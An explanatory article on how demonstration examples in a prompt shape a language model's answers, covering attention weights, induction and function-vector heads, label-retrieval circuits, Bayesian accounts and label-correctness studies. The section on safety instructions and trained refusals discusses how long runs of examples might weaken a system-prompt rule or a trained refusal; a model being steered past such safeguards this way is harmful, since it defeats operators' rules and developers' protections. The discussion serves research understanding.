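# How demonstration examples steer which parts of a prompt a language model attends to

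## What are demonstration examples, and what does it mean to attend to part of a prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It receives a passage, called the prompt, and writes its answer one small piece at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next piece. People who build products on these models often put worked examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with the answer they want. The model then tends to treat a new input the same way. Researchers call these examples demonstrations, or shots.

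Demonstrations are useful because they show what a description leaves vague. As a side effect, they can also change how much the answer depends on other parts of the prompt, including rules the model should follow. People often describe this by saying that examples change what the model "attends to". That phrase has at least three meanings, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

### What a prompt contains

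Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here is a short prompt for labelling the sentiment of film reviews.

> Label each film review as positive or negative.
>
> Review: A warm and funny film. Label: positive
>
> Review: I left after an hour. Label: negative
>
> Review: The cast rescues a weak script. Label:

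The first line is an instruction. Two demonstrations follow, each pairing an input with a label, and the last line contains the query, the input the model must answer. In *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) write a demonstration as a pair $(q_i, a_i)$ and the whole prompt as $q_1 a_1 \ldots q_k a_k q_*$, where $q_*$ is the query.

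Adapting to a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the practice famous with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% with one demonstration (one-shot) and 71.2% with as many as would fit in its 2,048-token prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). "Learning" may be too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For film reviews, the second seems more likely.

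A prompt in a commercial product has more parts. The operator, the person or company that builds the product, writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. Documents, demonstrations and earlier turns of the conversation may follow, and the user's latest message comes last. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends placing long documents near the top, above the instructions, examples and query. An older Anthropic guide, *multishot prompting*, advises using three to five varied examples. The model receives all of these parts as one long sequence of tokens, however they are arranged.

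A passage can work as a demonstration even if nobody meant it as one. If a user has already had ten reviews labelled in the same conversation, the earlier turns are ten inputs with ten responses. In the retrieval systems that Luo and colleagues survey, a search program picks solved cases that resemble the query and inserts them as demonstrations. A customer-service tool that fetches old tickets with the staff's replies also inserts input-response pairs, even if it fetches them only for the facts they contain. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, keeps a record of each situation and what it did, which becomes part of the prompt for its next step. The prompt doesn't show whether any of these examples was intended as a demonstration unless someone writes that in it. An experiment is needed to find out how strongly the unplanned ones affect the model, because their form alone doesn't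 show this.

### How attention works

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, then a second step processes each position separately.

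The attention step consists of several units, or heads, that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt: every token has one.) To update position $i$, the head compares the query vector of $i$ with the key vector of each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$ to keep the numbers moderate, and the result is a score:

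$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A function with the name softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The output of the head is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(s_{in})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In a simplified example, a head at the last position of the sentiment prompt, where the label must come next, attends to only three tokens: the prompt's opening token with a score of 2, the label "positive" with a score of 1, and the label "negative" with a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each value vector can be simplified to a single number, its push towards the answer "positive". If these numbers are 0.1, 2 and −1, multiplying them by the weights gives contributions of about 0.07, 0.49 and −0.09,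 for a total of 0.47. The opening token therefore gets about two thirds of the attention weight but contributes only about a seventh of the output.

A model that generates text masks all positions after $i$ when it processes position $i$. It can therefore use the demonstrations when it processes the query that follows them, but it processes the demonstrations without any information about the query.

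A model computes attention separately in many heads, each with its own weights at every position. The original 2017 transformer had eight heads in each attention step, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 in total. Some heads have identifiable functions. Induction heads find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it, and function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. A head's weights must sum to one, so more weight on some text leaves less for the rest. This constraint is the basis of the attention dilution hypothesis, that added text weakens an instruction by drawing weight away from it.

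### Three senses of "attends to"

*Attention weight* is the quantity $\alpha_{ij}$. Researchers measure it by reading it from the model as it runs, and they usually average over heads, layers or positions. This takes little compute and produces attractive visualizations.

*Causal influence* means that the state of an internal part of the model, such as a head or layer, makes a difference to the output. Establishing this requires an intervention, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods, describes two. Ablation sets an internal state to zero or to its average and measures how the output changes. Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. For example, one could run the sentiment prompt as written, run it again with its two labels swapped, and then repeat the swapped run with a single head's output taken from the original run. If the answer moves back towards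 the original one, that head carries information about the labels. Researchers often express the result as a share of the full change, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a score near 1 as a sign that the component is enough by itself to transmit the information.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the same method to prompts that tell a model not to produce a certain target. The experiment ran 250 prompts with and without this instruction, then copied states from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time. A copied state that raises the target's probability holds information that promotes the target, while a drop in probability means the layer normally suppresses the target.

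*Reliance* is how much the output would change if a given part of the prompt were different. Researchers can measure it without access to the model's internals by editing the prompt and comparing the answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and saw accuracy fall by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of their 12 models. Regardless of their attention weights, those models relied little on the pairing of each input with its correct label.

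An operator cares about reliance, because they want to know whether a rule still governs the answer. Causal influence matters for explaining why. Tests of either can mislead. An edit to a prompt can change several things at once, such as its length and wording. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that patching can flip a model's behaviour through an internal direction that the undisturbed model never uses. Patching can therefore overstate a component's role. Ablation can understate it, because dormant backup components may take over when the usual one is disabled. Deleting demonstrations from a prompt can mislead in a similar way. If five examples all show the same format, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even if their format affects the answer.

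### Why a high weight need not mean high reliance

One reason is that an attention weight measures how much of a value vector enters the sum above, not what the vector contains. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) splits a token's contribution to an attention layer's output into three factors: the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and how closely the value vector's direction matches the output's. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions.

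That figure is low mostly because of the first token of the text. Without it, attention weight explained 44.9%, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%. A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the leftover weight tends to collect on an uninformative token, called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

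Such tokens can still affect the model's output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. The vector points slightly against those of the other tokens and seems to cancel noise from many small attention weights. This effect is unrelated to what the token means, so an analyst would be wrong to take its large weight as a sign that the model "focuses on the opening words".

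Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. After a few layers, the vector at the position of the label "positive" also carries information from the review before it, so weight on that position may really be weight on the review. Information can also reach the output by routes that a given attention plot doesn't show. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a small transformer for a problem in number theory, whose inputs include one value for each of a series of primes. The primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when activation patching was used to rank the primes by their effect on the output, 31 came first, although its attention weight in the head shown was close to zero, and 11 was not in the top ten. This is one specialised model, but it shows that attention weight can either overstate or understate an input's effect on the output.

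Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions well before chatbots. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. They deleted words one at a time to see how the prediction changed. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the dataset and class. They could also substitute quite different weights without changing the answer. For one hostile film review, the original weights stressed the word "waste" and the substitutes stressed "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times, which is firmly negative. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) similarly found that the highest weight in a text often had little effect on the decision.

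Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the substitution argument. They argued that the parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, so weights imposed from outside don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that a set of weights may be useful as one of several explanations. They fed different weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753, compared with 0.503 for substitute weights and 0.404 for equal weights on all words. The original weights evidently carried information about which words mattered.

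This is a good reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. It gives much less support for inferring what a model relies on from those weights, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results as convincing. The two sides mainly disagreed about what should count as an explanation, and hardly disagreed about whether weights predict the effect of deleting words. The numbers also don't carry over directly to present models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many.

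In transformers, attention weights contain useful information about which tokens a model relies on, but the usual practice of averaging them can obscure it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, weights averaged over all heads predicted this effect poorly. The researchers then learned a separate coefficient for each head, using 2,000 texts with 32 random deletions each. The resulting combination of weights did about as well as running many deletions on every new text. Without this kind of calibration against measured effects, a report that examples shifted a model's attention is best read as a hypothesis about its behaviour.

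### Safety instructions and trained refusals

Suppose the operator of the review service adds the line "Never repeat a reviewer's name" to the system prompt. This is a safety instruction, a rule in the prompt meant to keep the model from causing some harm. Each of its tokens has a key vector and a value vector in every head, so the rule can gain or lose attention weight. All three measurements apply to it, since one can read the attention weights on its tokens, patch the states that carry it, or delete the line and see what changes.

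A trained refusal is a tendency to decline harmful requests that lies in the model's weights. A developer instils it before any operator writes a prompt, and it is present when the system prompt is empty. It has no tokens, and therefore no attention weight that a demonstration could take away. (The word "weight" is unlucky here: the model's weights are fixed by training, and attention weights arise anew with each prompt.)

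Model developers also rank rules by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. This ranking shows which rule should take precedence, but not whether a rule reaches the model through the prompt, training or both.

We can't assume that a result about safety instructions also holds for trained refusals. Suppose twenty harmless examples make a model stop following the rule about names because it attends less to the rule's tokens. A trained refusal can't weaken for the same reason, since it has no such tokens. But examples might still weaken it, because the harmful request that triggers it does consist of tokens, which the model processes in light of everything before them. Examples might change how the model represents the request, or make compliance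 the more likely continuation, without reducing attention to any instruction.

The inference fails in the other direction too. If a long run of examples overcomes a trained refusal, a written rule might still hold, because it states the exception in plain words within the same prompt. Or it might fail sooner, since models also learn to obey written rules through training. Luo and colleagues describe how developers fine-tune models on instructions for many tasks so that they will follow new ones. A model that breaks a safety instruction can behave the same way whether the rule lost its influence inside the model or the tendency to obey rules weakened while the rule itself remained intact.

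System prompt rules and trained refusals often overlap in practice. An operator may forbid a model to help with weapons when it would have refused anyway, and if it still refuses after twenty examples, nobody can tell whether the rule or the training was responsible. Deleting the rule and rerunning the test gives a partial answer. It is cleaner to study instructions with a rule that has no counterpart in training, such as a ban on a harmless word, and to study trained refusal with an empty system prompt.

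## How does a model turn examples into an answer?

The film-review prompt ends with "Label:", and the model has to continue with "positive", although the last review appears nowhere else in the prompt. It could copy the word from a demonstration, but it would have to pick one with the right label. Researchers have identified several kinds of attention head that help the model do this, and for simple labelling tasks they can now trace much of the path from the demonstrations to the answer.

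### Induction heads

Much of the later work starts from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

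One head can't do this alone, because the vector for B at first contains nothing about the token before it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on lists of items and labels. Each list ended by repeating one of its items. They could read the model's algorithm directly from its weights. In the first layer, each label attends to the item before it and copies that item into its own vector. In the second layer, the final item attends to the label whose vector now contains the matching item. The output layer then produces that label.

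Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. During the same period, the models became much better at using what came earlier in a passage. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units) to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable.

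This was only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. One-layer models never made the jump, as expected if the jump requires two layers of attention, but they did make it when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token. Disabling the induction heads in small models without per-position steps removed almost all of the gain. The researchers had no such test for large models and rated their evidence there as correlational. They suggested that large models contain a looser version of the same mechanism, which matches similar rather than identical text. The film-review prompt would need that version, since the final review repeats none of the earlier ones.

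### Function-vector heads

In two separate projects, Eric Todd, Roee Hendel and their colleagues found a different mechanism. To locate it for a given task, researchers record an attention head's average output over prompts with proper demonstrations. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the correct answer becomes much more likely, the head carries information about the task. The heads with the largest effects are called function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector. Adding this vector to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task when the prompt contains no useful demonstrations.

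In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. They then disabled between 1 and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, except in the smallest model, where the two kinds mattered about equally. The difference grew with model size.

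Earlier studies had found that disabling induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found this too at first. But heads that score high on induction also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, and vice versa, so disabling one kind can also disable some of the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still hurt accuracy a lot when they spared the top induction heads.

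The conflict with Olsson and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. On the older measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. The term "in-context learning" had been used for two different abilities, predicting a text better as it goes on and performing a task from a few examples.

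The comparison favors function-vector heads because researchers pick them by their causal effect on few-shot answers, which is close to what the test then measures. They pick induction heads by their attention weights on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Induction may still matter during training. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and strong function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one.

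It is less clear how separate demonstrations combine into one function vector. Their contributions need not simply add, even though a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) points out that removing one demonstration can change the attention weights on all the others.

Function vectors seem most useful where copying can't work. After "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago", the correct answer to "Egypt" is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights. A compact signal for "country to capital" is enough to retrieve it. In a labelling task, the answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it.

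### Labels as a memory inside the prompt

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) outlined how this search works in Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion weights. The model first condenses each input into the vector of the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Attention heads then copy this summary into the label token, whether or not the label is correct. At the query, other heads find label tokens whose stored summary resembles the query and copy those labels.

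*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the process in much finer detail in three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. These were base models, not further trained to follow instructions. The prompts contained up to twelve lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", followed by a new sentence and an arrow. Labels like "foo" and "bar" have no set meaning, so the model has to work out from the prompt what they stand for.

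In Gao and Gao's account, each label token is a slot in a small memory. The slot's value is the label itself, here "bar", and its key is the class of the sentence before it, here a complaint. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class from the sentence into the label token's vector. At the final arrow, about ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to the slots whose key matches the class of the new sentence and copy their labels. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, lower the probability of whichever label came last.

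To test this, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and patched states from one into the other. They scored each run by its margin, the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally probable, and at 2 nats the correct one is about seven times as probable. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-4B. The prompt sets differ between tests, so each effect is best compared with the control in its own row.

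| Change | Effect on margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt | −7.18 | |
| Patch in only eight readers' value vectors from that prompt | −2.16 | Their key vectors: +0.56 |
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | A sentence of the same class: +0.08 |
| Patch in only eight readers' key vectors from that prompt | −0.55 | Their value vectors: +0.10 |
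| Replace the query with a sentence of the other class | −1.33 | |
| Patch in only two heads' outputs from that prompt | −0.53 | Random pairs of heads: less than 0.05 in size |
| Disable 20 reader heads | −0.74 | 20 random heads: +0.02 |
| Disable 24 brake heads | +1.39 | 24 random heads: +0.22 |

The partial patches provide evidence that keys and values play separate roles. Exchanging the labels affects the answer through the value vectors at the label tokens, and changing a sentence affects it through the key vectors. Swapping one complaint for another has almost no effect, so the answer depends on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its other details. The largest effect in the table, −7.18 nats, is the least informative. Gao and Gao prove that patching the label tokens' keys and values at every layer must reproduce it in full in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the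 two prompts differ nowhere else.

The query also needs a class, and two heads supply 40% of its effect in Qwen. The other two models spread this step over more heads. In Qwen, the readers' output then reaches the answer by three routes: a quarter to a third passes through attention heads in the last six layers, about 40% passes through the late per-position steps, and the rest goes straight to the output.

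No single reader is necessary. Disabling the most important one lowers the margin by only 0.09 nats, and no head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. A heat map of one head's attention therefore shows very little of the process. The brakes are just as spread out. Disabling them nearly triples the margin but makes the model favour the most recent label, because the readers attend more strongly to later slots and the brakes offset this bias.

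### The gate and the default

Arrows and colons also occur in text without demonstrations, where copying a label would usually be a mistake. In Qwen, retrieval depends heavily on whether any label has appeared more than once in the prompt. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

When no label repeats, the reader heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt. One strong reader head puts 0.91 of its attention weight there. The start of the prompt is again acting as an attention sink, where a head's attention goes by default when it has nothing to copy.

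A repeated label changes this through a signal that Gao and Gao call the gate. Sixteen heads in the early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Other heads collect the result at the final arrow, where it changes the readers' query vectors. In three strong readers, the signal lowers the sink's score relative to a matching slot by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, which cuts the ratio of the sink's attention weight to the slot's by a factor of about 6 to 38. When Gao and Gao disabled the early heads and added the signal by hand to prompts without repeated labels, the margin rose by 0.58 nats, and the reader that had put 0.91 of its weight on the sink put 0.37 there.

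The gate is the least complete part of the account. Only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer passes through the readers' query vectors, and how the rest reaches the answer is unknown. The gate's strength also varies by model. Llama still gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Disabling the early heads shifts the signal as expected in all three models, but it affects the answer as expected only in Qwen.

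A further experiment suggests why such a gate exists. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. No gate formed when copying helped in every prompt, but when they made the correct label unpredictable in prompts without repeats, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

### A fixed attention budget

One might expect a reader to pay more attention to the matching slots as their number grows. The softmax formula predicts this. Suppose a prompt has $N$ slots, of which $n$ match the query. Each matching slot has the score $L$, the others have the score 0, and the sink has the score $L_{\text{sink}}$. If the remaining positions together contribute $r$, the share of attention on the matching slots is

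$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}}$$

If, for example, a match scores 2, the sink scores 3, and $r = 0$, six matching slots out of twelve together get 63% of the attention, and nine out of eighteen get 70%.

Gao and Gao fitted this formula to each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It described most heads well and predicted attention on prompts with a single slot per class fairly accurately. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, predicting too much attention for more than 90% of heads. A reader's total attention to the matching slots hardly grew. One Qwen head put 18% of its weight on six matching slots and 19% on nine, so the average slot's share fell from about 3% to 2%. The sink's share was also nearly constant, at about 35% in the sharpest Qwen readers.

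Each reader therefore gives a roughly fixed share of its attention to matching slots, and adding examples splits that share among more of them. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why. If this pattern holds more widely, adding examples of the same kind need not draw more of a head's attention away from the rest of the prompt. But these prompts contained no instructions, so we can't tell from this result whether examples dilute attention to an instruction.

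### How far the account reaches

The main account covers three models of 3 to 4 billion weights choosing between two labels, with short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao exclude instruction following, long tasks and choices among many classes, but they found the same types of head and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The heads they identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B still retrieved the labels in the instruction-trained version.

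When Gao and Gao used meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, the margin had two parts of similar size in all three models. One part, 2.7 to 2.9 nats, followed the demonstrations, and the other, 2.2 to 2.7 nats, followed what the words mean. The memory explains only the first part. The same may well be true of "positive" and "negative" in the film-review prompt.

Within these limits, Gao and Gao found retrieval but no step that resembles fitting a rule. Examples therefore can't teach the model a distinction it doesn't already represent. Properties such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters never became usable keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing key by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps worked once they had something to match.

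This seems compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings. Gao and Gao describe their reader heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. Random tokens have no classes, so a test that uses them could easily miss such heads. Gao and Gao also compare the class signal at the query to a function vector. The older division into two mechanisms may partly reflect how researchers score heads.

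### Instructions take a partly separate route

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether a written instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" produces the same internal signal as a list of countries and capitals. They extended the function-vector method to instructions by comparing prompts that describe a task with prompts that contain unrelated text or an instruction for another task. In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors raised accuracy on queries without any instruction or example from below 20% to above 50%.

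The most important heads for demonstrations were mostly different from those for instructions. Of the top 20 for each, 7 were shared in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these counts were the same in the base and instruction-trained versions. This overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B would share fewer than one on average.

Heads chosen for instructions were more useful for demonstrations than heads chosen for demonstrations were for instructions. The effects of demonstrations were concentrated in a few strong heads, while those of instructions were spread across more heads, so a list of 20 probably leaves out more of the instruction mechanism. Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. In some cases, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from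 a stronger intervention.

Because examples and instructions work through mostly separate attention heads, each can add its own signal to the model's vectors, and the two signals may meet only later, where they sum. Examples could then outweigh an instruction without taking any attention from it. If both used the same heads, attention dilution would be a natural explanation for that effect. The separate-signal account is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues never tested prompts in which instructions and examples conflict. They also studied simple tasks in models of at most 8 billion weights, and they note that another method might still find a shared representation.

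### Examples as evidence about the task

Another line of research treats each demonstration as evidence about which task the prompt sets, without referring to attention heads. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs how its text continues. To predict text well, a model must infer the concept from what it has seen so far, and demonstrations trigger the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the concept that fits best is one in which a nationality follows "Marie Curie was".

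For a finite list of possible tasks $t$, the prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x_q, t)\; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $x_q$ is the query and $y$ the answer. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) writes out the second factor, the posterior, for a prompt with an instruction $i$ and $N$ demonstrations:

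$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi(t)\; p(i \mid t)\; p(x_q \mid t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, y_n \mid t)$$

The prior $\pi(t)$ is the probability of task $t$ before the prompt. The instruction contributes one factor, and each demonstration contributes another. Suppose everything except the demonstrations favours task A over task B by 100 to 1, and each demonstration is three times as probable under B. After four demonstrations the odds for B are 81 to 100, and after five they are 243 to 100. In log odds, B starts 4.6 nats behind and gains 1.1 with each demonstration. The probability of B therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, rising steeply around the fourth and fifth demonstrations, and then levelling off near one.

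Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, a model will settle on the correct concept as examples accumulate. The model must match its training text perfectly, and the correct concept must be among those it learned. Each demonstration must also provide more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between demonstrations, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which is rare in ordinary text. In this account, examples count only if they help identify the task, so twenty examples that fit two tasks equally well favour neither. In controlled experiments, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations that identify the task.

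Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to real language models. They mainly studied the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, giving it up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona. Its answers followed S-shaped curves, and the fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out measurements. Those measurements came from the same five datasets, at other strengths of a direct intervention on the language model's activations, so the correlation doesn't show that a fitted curve carries over to a new task.

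To get this fit, Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give independent examples equal weight on average, but in these models each further example counted for less. One reason might be that all the examples share a fixed attention budget, but neither study tested this.

The Bayesian view describes only how outputs change, not the computation inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training on many tasks rewards predictions close to the Bayesian ones, although the model never applies Bayes' rule to an explicit prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that training also fixes the balance between the prior and the examples, which users cannot adjust directly.

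Bayesian inference describes a model's outputs only approximately. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian reasoner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property requires the reasoner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. The order of the demonstrations also shouldn't matter, because the product in the posterior stays the same, but when Gao and Gao reordered twelve demonstrations, the margin moved by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

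## Do the examples need correct labels?

Suppose someone swaps the labels in the film-review prompt, so that the warm and funny film is labeled "negative". The reviews now have the wrong labels, but the prompt still contains film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative", and the same layout. How much the swap matters depends on how much the model relies on the pairing of reviews with labels rather than on these other features. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions, largely because they corrupted the labels in different ways and tested different models.

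### What random labels leave intact

Min and colleagues found that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Their 12 models were six networks, each used in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the review, while the channel method picks the label after which the review is most probable. The networks had between 774 million and 175 billion weights. The tests used 16 demonstrations per prompt and covered 26 datasets, although the two largest networks ran on only six of them.

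Even labels that were all wrong often did little harm. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement that correctly labeled demonstrations gave over no demonstrations. On classification tasks, its score dropped by nearly 10 points but was still higher than without demonstrations.

Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations. They used nine datasets to test GPT-J and MetaICL, a smaller model with extra training in using demonstrations. The table illustrates the changes with film reviews.

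| Change | Illustration | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | "A warm and funny film", negative | 0 to 5 points |
| Random labels, and text from an unrelated source | "The lithograph is in good condition", negative | A further 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words as labels | "A warm and funny film", wave | A further 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
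| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | "A warm and funny film" | Most or all of the benefit of demonstrations |

The last row concerns format. MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels from the right set. It did significantly worse when the prompt listed only the labels. Pairing text with labels therefore helped even when the two were unrelated.

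Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned to do these tasks, and that demonstrations mainly specified the kind of input and the possible answers. This is plausible for sentiment, since any large collection of text contains many reviews that their writers call positive or negative. The conclusion can't hold for a task that the model could learn only from the input-label pairs in the demonstrations, and Min and colleagues warned that demonstrations may fail for such tasks.

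### When wrong labels are costly

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences. On one set of hate-speech posts, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between prompts with only correct labels and prompts with only wrong ones. To measure such effects, they varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

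$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

They called the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in their set-up, so changing every label from correct to wrong would lower the score by about 31 points. On individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because random labels are often correct by chance. With two classes, half of the labels stay correct, so the average slope implies a loss of about 15 points rather than 31. That is still well above 2.6, and differences in method probably account for the rest. Yoo and colleagues measured plain accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues used a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Half of the earlier results also came from the channel method, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels.

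Some tasks were also too hard for the models. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models barely beat random guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. Including these tasks in an average makes correct labels look unimportant.

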